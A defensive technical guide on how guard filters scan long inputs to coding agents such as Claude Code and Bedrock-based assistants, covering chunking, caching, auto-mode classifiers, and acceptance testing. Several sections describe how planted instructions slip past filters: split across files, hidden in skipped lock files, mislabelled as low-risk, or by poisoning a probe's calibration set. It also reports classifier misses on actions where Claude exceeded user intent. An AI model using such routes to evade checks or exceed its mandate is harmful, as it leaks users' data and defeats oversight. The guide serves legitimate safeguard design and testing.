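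With full rescanning, a passage that causes a false alarm blocks every later turn, as does a refused file that stays in the history. This can happen in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic warns that retrying won't help if earlier content in a conversation triggers a safety filter during one of Claude Code's own checks, and suggests starting a new conversation. With incremental scanning, the gateway can withhold the passage once and continue.

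To scan incrementally, the gateway skips a message only if it matches the stored fingerprint of one that has already passed, and it starts each new scan with the last few dozen tokens of the previous message. Many agents compact long conversations by replacing older turns with a summary. The summary is new text, so it needs its own scan even if the filter passed all the turns it replaces.

If the filter is itself a language model, prompt caching can reduce the computation needed for rescanning. The provider stores its computation for the beginning of a text and reuses it when the same beginning arrives again, which works well for a growing conversation. Meta's BERT-type filters can't benefit in the same way, because how they process each token depends on the text after it as well as before it.

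### Amazon's guidance for coding assistants

AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a team that tests a coding assistant with two developers and has no trouble. When all 15 developers start using it, Bedrock starts returning its "too many requests" error within minutes.

The errors in this scenario come from scanning the assistant's output. By default, Bedrock checks streamed text every 50 characters, so a 5,000-character function triggers 100 checks. AWS multiplies this by 15 developers to get 1,500 checks per second, which assumes that each developer's assistant writes a whole function, or about 1,250 tokens, every second.

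At a more ordinary 100 tokens a second, a function takes 12.5 seconds, so the full team would generate 120 checks a second and the two-developer pilot 16. If these checks count towards the quota of 50 calls a second that AWS announced for its largest regions in 2025, this slower rate fits the reported events better than AWS's own figure of a function a second. At AWS's figure, the pilot would have needed 200 calls a second and failed too. AWS recommends checking every 1,000 characters instead, which would bring the full team down to six calls a second at the slower rate.

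The bill rises in proportion to the number of safeguards. Checking 1,000 characters for harmful content, banned topics and sensitive information uses three text units. The content filter's categories, such as hate and violence, together count as one safeguard. With three safeguards, the 40-turn session would use 2,400 text units if the gateway scanned each piece of text once, and 49,200 if it rescanned everything.

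AWS's main advice is to scan content when it moves from one level of trust to another (a trust boundary). It names three of these boundaries: when the user's input arrives, when the model has finished its code, and when the agent is about to save or commit that code. The operator can skip the model's reasoning between these points. AWS also advises against rescanning the system prompt and the history on every turn. In its example, only the user's new message of about 200 characters goes to the filter.

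This advice handles the cost of scanning output well, but it leaves most of the input unchecked. Even if the developer typed 200 characters on each of the 40 turns, those messages would total about 2,000 tokens, or 1 per cent of the session. Most of the rest is files and command output.

For example, a developer might type "fix the failing test", and the agent might open a setup guide from an outside library. An instruction planted in that guide would reach the main model without being scanned. AWS's sample program for agents checks tool calls only if they write files or run code, and it checks what the agent sends to the tool, not what the tool returns. AWS's principle still covers the guide, even though the sample doesn't, because a file from an outside library crosses a trust boundary just as a user's message does.

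### Scanning tool results as they arrive

Another AWS post, *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, fills this gap. It warns that outside data can influence an agent before a filter on the model's input has evaluated that data. Its sample program checks the result of every tool call. If Bedrock flags the result, the program replaces it with an error message before the agent reads it, as some of the gateways described earlier do.

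The sample program labels tool results as output when it submits them to Bedrock, so Bedrock applies the operator's output policies. Those policies may not check for planted instructions, so an operator who copies the sample should test them with a harmless marker phrase or submit the results as input. The program also sends all the text from a tool result in one call, so a long file may exceed the regional quota and need splitting first.

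Scanning each tool result on arrival processes no more than the 200,000 tokens already counted for incremental scanning. It also lets the operator apply a stricter standard to files and web pages than to the developer's own messages. The gateway can do this only if it can identify the source of each piece of text, so the agent's program has to label tool results and keep the labels when it assembles the request.

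### Reusing results for unchanged files

Agents working on the same project read many of the same files. For example, if a repository has 500 files averaging 2,000 tokens each, and the agents of 15 developers each open 200 files a day, the filter processes 6 million tokens a day. With a shared cache of scan results, it processes at most 1 million on the first day, plus any files that change.

AWS's guidance includes a cache to avoid rescanning unchanged files that an assistant has written. The program calculates each file's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and skips the file if its hash matches one that passed before. The same method works for files the agent reads.

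A result is valid only for the filter and the rules that produced it. If the operator lowers the threshold or installs a better model, a file that passed yesterday might fail today. AWS's sample keeps its results in memory and ties them to one version of the guardrail, so a restart with a new version empties the cache. An operator who moves the results to a shared database loses that protection unless the lookup key contains everything that could change the result:

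```
key = hash(text) + filter version + policy version
      + chunk settings + source type
```

Each cache entry also needs an expiry date, because a supplier may update the model behind a commercial service without changing its name. The cache should never record a scan as clean if the scan failed or stopped early.

Hashing whole files wastes some work, since a one-line edit forces a rescan of the entire file. Hashing each chunk separately helps only if the program splits files at natural boundaries, such as the ends of functions. If it splits them at fixed positions, adding a line near the top shifts the text in all the later chunks and changes their hashes.

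The hash must also cover exactly the text the model receives. If a tool adds line numbers or returns only part of a file, the program can hash the tool's output, though it will find fewer matches.

Caching works for scans of text but not for decisions about actions. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that Claude Code checks actions against rules that each developer can extend, and that a developer's explicit request can lift some blocks. A request to "force-push this branch" authorises Claude Code to overwrite the code's shared history, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. The same command can therefore get different verdicts in two conversations, so it isn't safe to reuse a verdict from one in the other.

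### Instructions spread over several files

Scanning each file once also means the filter never checks two files together. One file might tell agents to follow the release checklist in another, and that checklist might list uploading the project's settings to an outside address as if it were a routine step. Each file could pass as ordinary documentation.

The gateway could scan the full conversation every tenth turn in addition to scanning new text. In the 40-turn example, this would raise the total from 200,000 tokens to 700,000, about a sixth of the number scanned if the gateway rescanned the full conversation every turn. But the extra scans help only if the filter's window can hold both files, which rules out chunks of 510 tokens. Wide scans of code are also less reliable. When Chen and colleagues used program code as filler, six filters' average recall fell from 84 per cent in the shortest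 texts to 49 per cent in the longest.

AWS's sample for saved files has a smaller version of the same weakness. It cuts files into pieces of 1,000 characters with no overlap, so a 20-character access key would be split between two pieces about 2 per cent of the time. The pattern for a key might then match neither part.

Checking the agent's actions offers another chance to catch an instruction split across files, because the agent would still upload the settings with a single command.

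### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code uses both kinds of check. In auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default in August 2026, automated checks replace most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design.

A probe on Anthropic's servers scans each tool result, including file contents, web pages and command output, before it enters the conversation. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning and the result still goes through. A false alarm therefore disrupts work very little, but the main model still receives the suspicious text. Anthropic's account of the design gives no maximum length for the tool results the probe can scan.

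In Claude Code, a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic, file reads and most edits inside the project skip this review, so the overhead comes mainly from shell commands and network access. The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but Claude Code removes all tool results. If a file contains an instruction to post passwords to a web address, the classifier receives the command that would post them but not the contents of the file.

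Removing tool results keeps text planted in them away from the classifier and makes its input much shorter. If tool results made up nine-tenths of the tokens in the 40-turn session, the classifier's copy would end at about 20,000 tokens instead of 200,000.

The classifier has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders only what the first has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the second cut that to 0.4 per cent. Both stages use the same text apart from the final instruction, so the second can reuse almost all of the first's computation through prompt caching. But the second stage also cleared some actions that it should have blocked, which raised the share of missed actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

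Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts to attack three Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. The latest Claude models resisted nearly as well without auto mode, with an average attack success rate of 0.09 per cent, so the test can't measure how much the probe and the classifier added.

### When a session outgrows the classifier

Even without tool results, a conversation can become too long for the classifier. Claude Code's documentation describes what happens next in unusual detail. Claude Code first holds back the action and tries to compact the conversation. If it can't, the outcome depends on how the session is running:

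| Kind of session | What happens to the action |
|---|---|
| Interactive | Claude Code asks the user to approve or deny it |
| Unattended, with no way to ask a person | The action doesn't run, and the session continues |
| Background subagent in an unattended run | The subagent gets an error, and the session continues |

A subagent is an agent to which another agent has delegated part of a task. According to an older version of Anthropic's *Error reference*, an unattended session stopped altogether because the conversation could only grow and a retry could not succeed.

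In newer sessions, Anthropic's servers can review actions as part of the main model's requests. If the conversation is too long for that check, Claude Code denies the action, and after ten responses in a row without a verdict it ends the turn. Actions that need review run only if the classifier or a person has approved them. File reads continue because they don't need the classifier's approval.

Asking the user keeps work moving, but this fallback comes late in a long session, when people are least likely to notice a problem. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time overall, but only about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer.

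Compaction can remove limits that a developer set earlier in the session. The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action. If the developer wrote "don't push until I review" at the start and the summary leaves it out, the classifier can no longer enforce it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings for any limit that must hold, because compaction doesn't affect those rules.

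Subagents can keep conversations short enough to avoid the problem. If four subagents each take ten of the 40 turns and start with an empty conversation, full rescanning uses about 1.1 million tokens instead of 4.1 million, plus the tokens for their instructions and reports. The gateway has to scan each report before the main agent reads it, because a planted instruction may have influenced the subagent. Claude Code has its classifier review the subagent's work at that point and puts a warning in front of a suspicious report.

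### Lock files, generated files and minified code

A length cap on single files affects repositories unevenly, because most source files are short but a few kinds of file are enormous. These include lock files, which record the exact version of every software package a project uses, often with a long checksum for each. They also include code generated by other programs and minified code, which has had its spaces and readable names removed to make it load faster.

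A 600-kilobyte lock file at two characters per token has 300,000 tokens, far above a cap of 65,536. Chunked scanning would split it into 653 chunks at the earlier settings. If each chunk had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the filter would block the file about half the time.

A gateway can safely leave such files out of the scan only if the main model doesn't read them either. If the gateway skips a file because of its name but still forwards it, an attacker can get an instruction past the filter by putting it in a file called `package-lock.json`, without the filler that a truncation bypass normally needs.

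Blocking the agent's file-reading tool isn't enough, because the agent can print the same file with a shell command or get matching lines from it by searching the repository. Deny rules can block some of this access, but Anthropic warns that in Claude Code's Code Mode, Claude can run shell commands in forms the rules don't match. Removing the files from the environment where the agent runs, or making them unreadable there, is more reliable. The gateway should still scan every tool result, whatever file it came from.

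An agent rarely needs a whole lock file. A small program can look up the version of one package and return a single line for the filter to scan. The agent can usually read the original source instead of generated or minified code. This doesn't work for a security review of outside packages, where the reviewer may need to inspect the minified code itself. That job needs a higher cap, a conventional malware scanner, or both.

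AWS's guidance describes a related shortcut for code that an assistant has written. A program searches the code and its file name for certain words, gives sensitive code a full scan, and doesn't scan apparently low-risk code until the developer commits it. One low-risk pattern is the word "test", but the program would also find those letters in "latest". Code that sends a file called `latest.json` to an outside server could count as low-risk if it contained none of the sensitive words, and it could run before it was committed and scanned.

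### False alarms from code and test data

Code contains many phrases that look harmful out of context. Programmers "kill" child processes, and the tests for a login page may include dozens of attack strings. A project that builds a content filter needs examples of the content it should block. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* announced that Bedrock's filters would detect harmful content in comments, variable and function names, and quoted text within code. This makes harmful content harder to hide in code, but harmless test data also appears in these places.

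Fake credentials cause a similar problem, because a test key has to look like a real key for the test to work. Claude Code's default rules for actions make an exception for test keys and placeholder passwords, but not for values copied from real secrets. The two can look identical, so the classifier has to distinguish them by where the value came from, which a filter can't determine from only one chunk of a file.

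At a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action, about 15 per cent of sessions with 40 reviewed actions would include a wrongful block, assuming independent mistakes. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, reports a denial, justified or not, in about 10 per cent of its sessions. Most of these probably cause little disruption, because Claude Code returns a denial to the agent as an ordinary tool result and the agent usually finds another way. Claude Code starts asking the user for permission again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

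When test data keeps triggering the filter, the operator can have a person review the particular file and exempt its exact hash. If anyone changes the file, the exemption stops applying and the filter scans it again. This is safer than exempting everything in a folder called `tests`, where an attacker could plant an instruction.

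## Checking that the length policy works and keeps working

A length cap, a chunk setting or an exemption can stop working without causing a visible error. The operator therefore needs to run an acceptance test on the whole guard pipeline before relying on it, and repeat the test when something changes. Boundary tests come first, because recall figures mean little if part of the text never reaches the filter. The operator then tests with harmful samples, and finally with harmless documents from real use.

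### Requests around each limit

For every limit in the pipeline, the operator sends requests one unit below it, exactly at it and one unit above it. Each request has two versions, one harmless and one ending with a marker phrase that the filter is known to flag. Up to the limit, the gateway should forward the harmless version and block the marked one. Above the limit, it should refuse both as too long. Without the marked version, the test would show only that the gateway accepted the text, not that the filter scanned all of it.

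The filler in a test request has to leave room for everything else the cap counts. If the cap is 8,000 tokens and the question and other counted text take 600, the request reaches the limit with 7,400 tokens of filler. The operator should also check the main model's usage log to confirm that refused requests never reached the model, since a user can get an error message after the model has read the text.

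The same six requests should go through every route by which text can enter: a typed message, an uploaded file, a link, a tool result and the earlier turns of a conversation. That makes 30 requests per limit, which a script can send in minutes. If the gateway refuses all links, it should refuse all six link requests for that reason.

Testing a length cap with a single long message isn't enough. Drupal's length guardrail ignores earlier turns by default, so a tester who tried only that would conclude that the cap worked and miss that a conversation can exceed it over several turns.

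Ready-made tests may be too coarse to find the exact boundary. LatticeFlow AI's test uses an estimate of four characters per token and adds a margin to make sure its request is over the limit, so a cap set slightly too high could still pass. The test also doesn't check what the guard filter read.

Optional features can add their own length limits. Model Armor lets operators write exclusion rules, which exempt chosen words or patterns from detection, but it applies these rules only to the first 0.5 MB of a text. According to Google Cloud, if a longer text triggers a match that no rule covers in that first part, the filter returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, so a "skipped" result can mean that the filter detected something. An operator who uses exclusion rules should therefore include a marked text of more than 0.5 MB in the test and save the `messageItems` field, which gives the reason for the skip.

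### Harmful samples at several lengths and positions

The second part measures recall by placing known harmful samples from a public benchmark in harmless text at several lengths and positions. Chen and colleagues' grid of eight lengths and five positions is a good starting point, with lengths running up to the longest request the service accepts. The operator should send the samples through the gateway at the production threshold and record refusals for length in their own column, because counting them as detections would inflate recall.

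The benchmark's size limits the precision of its results. Chen and colleagues used 8,800 harmful passages across eight lengths, or about 1,100 per length. If those are split evenly among the five positions, each combination of length and position has about 220. Some of these passages are model answers, which an operator testing a filter for requests would leave out.

With chunked scanning, the operator also has to test passages that straddle the cuts between chunks, because evenly spaced test positions land there only by chance. With 510-token chunks and a 50-token overlap, the first chunk ends at token 510 and the second begins at token 461. A 150-token passage is hardest to catch when it starts at token 411, because each chunk then contains only 100 of its tokens. The operator should repeat the test at a few later cuts, including the last one. The operator has to count positions from the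 start of the text that the gateway splits, because a system prompt or an earlier message shifts every cut.

The report should give recall and the number of samples for each combination. Suppose recall is 95 per cent in 39 of 40 combinations and zero in the last, because the gateway drops the final chunk of the longest texts. The average would still be about 93 per cent.

### How many samples to test

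If a filter misses a share p of harmful inputs, the chance that it catches all of n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If there are no misses in 300 trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most 0.99 per cent. The shortcut 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives about the same limit, 1 per cent.

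Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against reading the rule of three as a limit of three events in a future sample. A filter with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would miss more than three of the next 300 samples about a third of the time.

The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Thirty rewordings of each of ten attacks are not 300 independent samples, and 300 attacks in English provide no bound for Korean. An attacker who studies the filter will look for inputs unlike the ones it catches. When many combinations are tested, some can also show no misses by chance. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent in all 40 combinations, about two would show no misses in 300 trials.

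Few guard filters will catch every one of 300 harmful passages. If recall is 80 per cent, 300 samples measure it to within about 4.5 percentage points, which is enough to compare two filters or notice a serious decline. A perfect score is a more realistic requirement for coverage. To test coverage, the operator can send 300 texts of random length through randomly chosen routes, each with an obvious marker at a random depth, and investigate every marker that reaches the main model.

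### Harmless documents and recorded sessions

The third part measures refusals and false alarms on long documents and repositories from real use. The operator should draw the sample from every user group and leave out any document used to set the filter's threshold. For coding agents, replaying recorded sessions is more realistic than scanning files one by one, because the history grows with each turn. A person should read whatever the filter flags, since some of these documents may contain actual attacks.

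A random sample may contain few of the texts that cause problems. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a test plan for commercial AI security products, lists eight scenarios of harmless traffic that can be used as a checklist. They include security training that discusses jailbreaks, malicious text quoted for analysis, explanations of system commands, prompts in mixed scripts, and requests to summarise contracts or audit reports.

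The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the gateway blocks three of 300 harmless documents, the observed rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6 per cent. The operator should set acceptable rates before seeing the results, with a separate figure for each important user group.

### A trial without blocking

The next step is to run the filter on live traffic without letting it block anything. LiteLLM's Model Armor integration has a mode for this called `logging_only`. It scans the logged request and the finished answer, then records `success`, `guardrail_flagged` or `guardrail_failed_to_respond` without changing the answer the user gets.

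This mode doesn't scan inline documents or the arguments of tool calls, so a month of clean results wouldn't measure false alarms on uploaded contracts, which may make up most of the long text. The mode also covers only successful calls, so requests that the main model rejected as too long would not appear. Because the scan doesn't delay users, the trial can't test whether they would tolerate the wait.

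By default, LiteLLM also keeps Model Armor's raw response out of its logs. Before the trial, the operator should send a harmless text over the token limit and check whether LiteLLM records the skipped filter as a success or a failure. Setting `sanitize_error_detail` to `false` restores the full response for this check.

An operator who needs results for documents can copy the requests to a second gateway that has blocking switched on and a dummy program in place of the main model. Users don't notice the trial, and the copies go through the same checks as they would in production. The trial can't show how people will react to refusals, for example by splitting a document or resubmitting it repeatedly. Any existing filter should stay on during the trial, because the second gateway blocks only copies and so doesn't protect anyone.

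### What to record in production

A few measurements for each request will reveal most later failures. The gateway can store them without keeping the text.

| Measure | Change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of forwarded requests | Any value below 100% | A new route, a gateway bug or silent truncation |
| Requests "not fully scanned" | Sudden rise | An outage, a lower quota or a new supplier limit |
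| Requests "not fully scanned" | Sudden fall to zero | A higher supplier limit, or a gateway that now treats skipped texts as clean |
| Refusals, by cause and user group | Rise in one group | A new file type, a faulty program or a false alarm on that group's subject |
| Chunks per request | Rise with no change in text length | A new tokeniser or smaller chunks |
| Chunks per request | Fall with no change in text length | Truncation before the text is split |
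| Scanning time per chunk | Rise | An overloaded filter or slower hardware |
| Scanning time per chunk | Sharp fall | Reused results, or a filter that reads less of each chunk |

Adding up chunk lengths overstates coverage when chunks overlap, because the shared tokens are counted twice. With 510-token chunks and a 50-token overlap, the total for a long text is about 111 per cent of its length. If the gateway skipped the last tenth of the text, the total would still be about 100 per cent. The gateway therefore has to count each token once, by recording the start and end of every scanned chunk and looking for gaps.

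Most providers report how many input tokens the main model processed when they bill for it, which gives an independent check on the filter's count. The two counts won't match exactly because the tokenisers differ, but their ratio should stay fairly steady for similar text. If the filter normally counts 5 per cent more tokens than the model and one day counts 70 per cent fewer, some program is probably adding text after the scan.

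Alerts on unusually long prompts can flag legitimate requests. The log-analysis company Splunk has a detection rule for prompts to Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service that are far longer than average, and it warns that complex questions and long conversations can trigger the rule. An average across all users will be far too low for lawyers or coding agents, so each group needs its own baseline.

### When to repeat the tests

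A new main model can have a larger context window or read file types that the old one ignored. This doesn't change a separate guard filter's scores, but it may change how much text the filter has to cover, so the operator should repeat the boundary tests on every route.

If the service uses a probe, replacing the main model can also change the false alarm rate, because the probe works on that model's internal signals. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying models without changing the probes or thresholds. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent.

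AUROC, a common quality measure, would not have shown this. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but many harmless prompts can cross the threshold. The operator therefore has to measure recall and false alarms at the threshold in use.

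Shire and Kim restored the intended false alarm rate by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated model and choosing a new threshold. This needs no new labels, but an attacker could weaken the probe by tampering with the stored set. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of the 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, the threshold rose so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7 per cent of harmful prompts, so only a few people should be able to change the set.

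A new guard filter needs the complete acceptance test, even if the supplier calls it a minor update. Three of the model updates that Shire and Kim list changed the maximum text length in the model's settings, and one of those cut it from 131,072 tokens to 32,768. Another update enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 entries to 32,768. A similar change to an operator's filter could change how many tokens the same text produces, so a chunk that used to fit might no longer fit.

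Operators should also rerun the boundary tests whenever they change the gateway version or add a tool, file type or entry route. For example, an operator who returned to a version of LiteLLM before 1.92.0 to fix an unrelated fault would stop scanning attached documents.

Suppliers can change a hosted filter without the operator doing anything, as Google has done several times with Model Armor's limits. A short daily check can catch such changes. For each route, a script sends one harmless text at the maximum length and another with a marker at the end. An unexpected result should prompt the full boundary tests.

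### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor needs evidence about the pipeline as it runs now. Useful items include:

- the list of filters, with each limit, its unit and the date of the last check
- recall for each length and position, with sample counts, the threshold and the versions tested
- refusals and false alarms on harmless documents, by user group
- log entries for several long requests, showing which parts the filter scanned and what the main model received
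- every exemption, with its owner and expiry date
- the change history of the model, filter, tokeniser and gateway, next to the dates of the tests

The auditor should also choose a request length, a route and a depth, and watch the operator send a matching request with a marker at that depth. This takes a few minutes and is harder for the operator to prepare for than a request for documents.

For high-risk services, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a more demanding kind of evidence. Testers try to get harmful requests past safeguards similar to those the developer will deploy, which produces a curve for each tester showing how much effort evasion takes. For long requests, such tests would measure how much work it takes to find text that the filter doesn't read. They should use the real gateway settings, because one different length limit could change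 the result completely.

Existing assurance schemes are much less demanding. myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering* reproduces a control from AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. The control is optional, has a 12-month cycle and lists a screenshot of the moderation tool's configuration as typical evidence. A screenshot can show that a filter is switched on, but not how much of a 40-page contract it scans. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to confirm that an audit includes input and output validation. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, requires monitoring to ensure that input filters work as expected. None of these provisions mentions long inputs, but they give an auditor a reason to ask about them.

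SecureIQLab's test plan comes closer. One scenario checks that a product blocks oversized prompts meant to exhaust computing resources, and another checks that it doesn't mistake a long, legitimate document for such an attack. But a product could pass both by blocking only enormous prompts and truncating everything else before scanning it. A third scenario covers instructions hidden in retrieved documents, but its published objective doesn't specify how long the documents are or where in them the instructions appear. SecureIQLab provides the details only on request.

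OWASP's AISVS may help an auditor turn a general requirement into a specific test. OWASP says the standard's companion research wiki suggests audit steps, tools and evidence to collect for every requirement.

A buyer who wants evidence of how well the filter handles long inputs can require it in the contract. The supplier would have to report recall at every tested length up to the cap, with harmful text placed at five positions and on chunk boundaries. It would also have to repeat the tests within a set number of days after any change to the filter or its limits.
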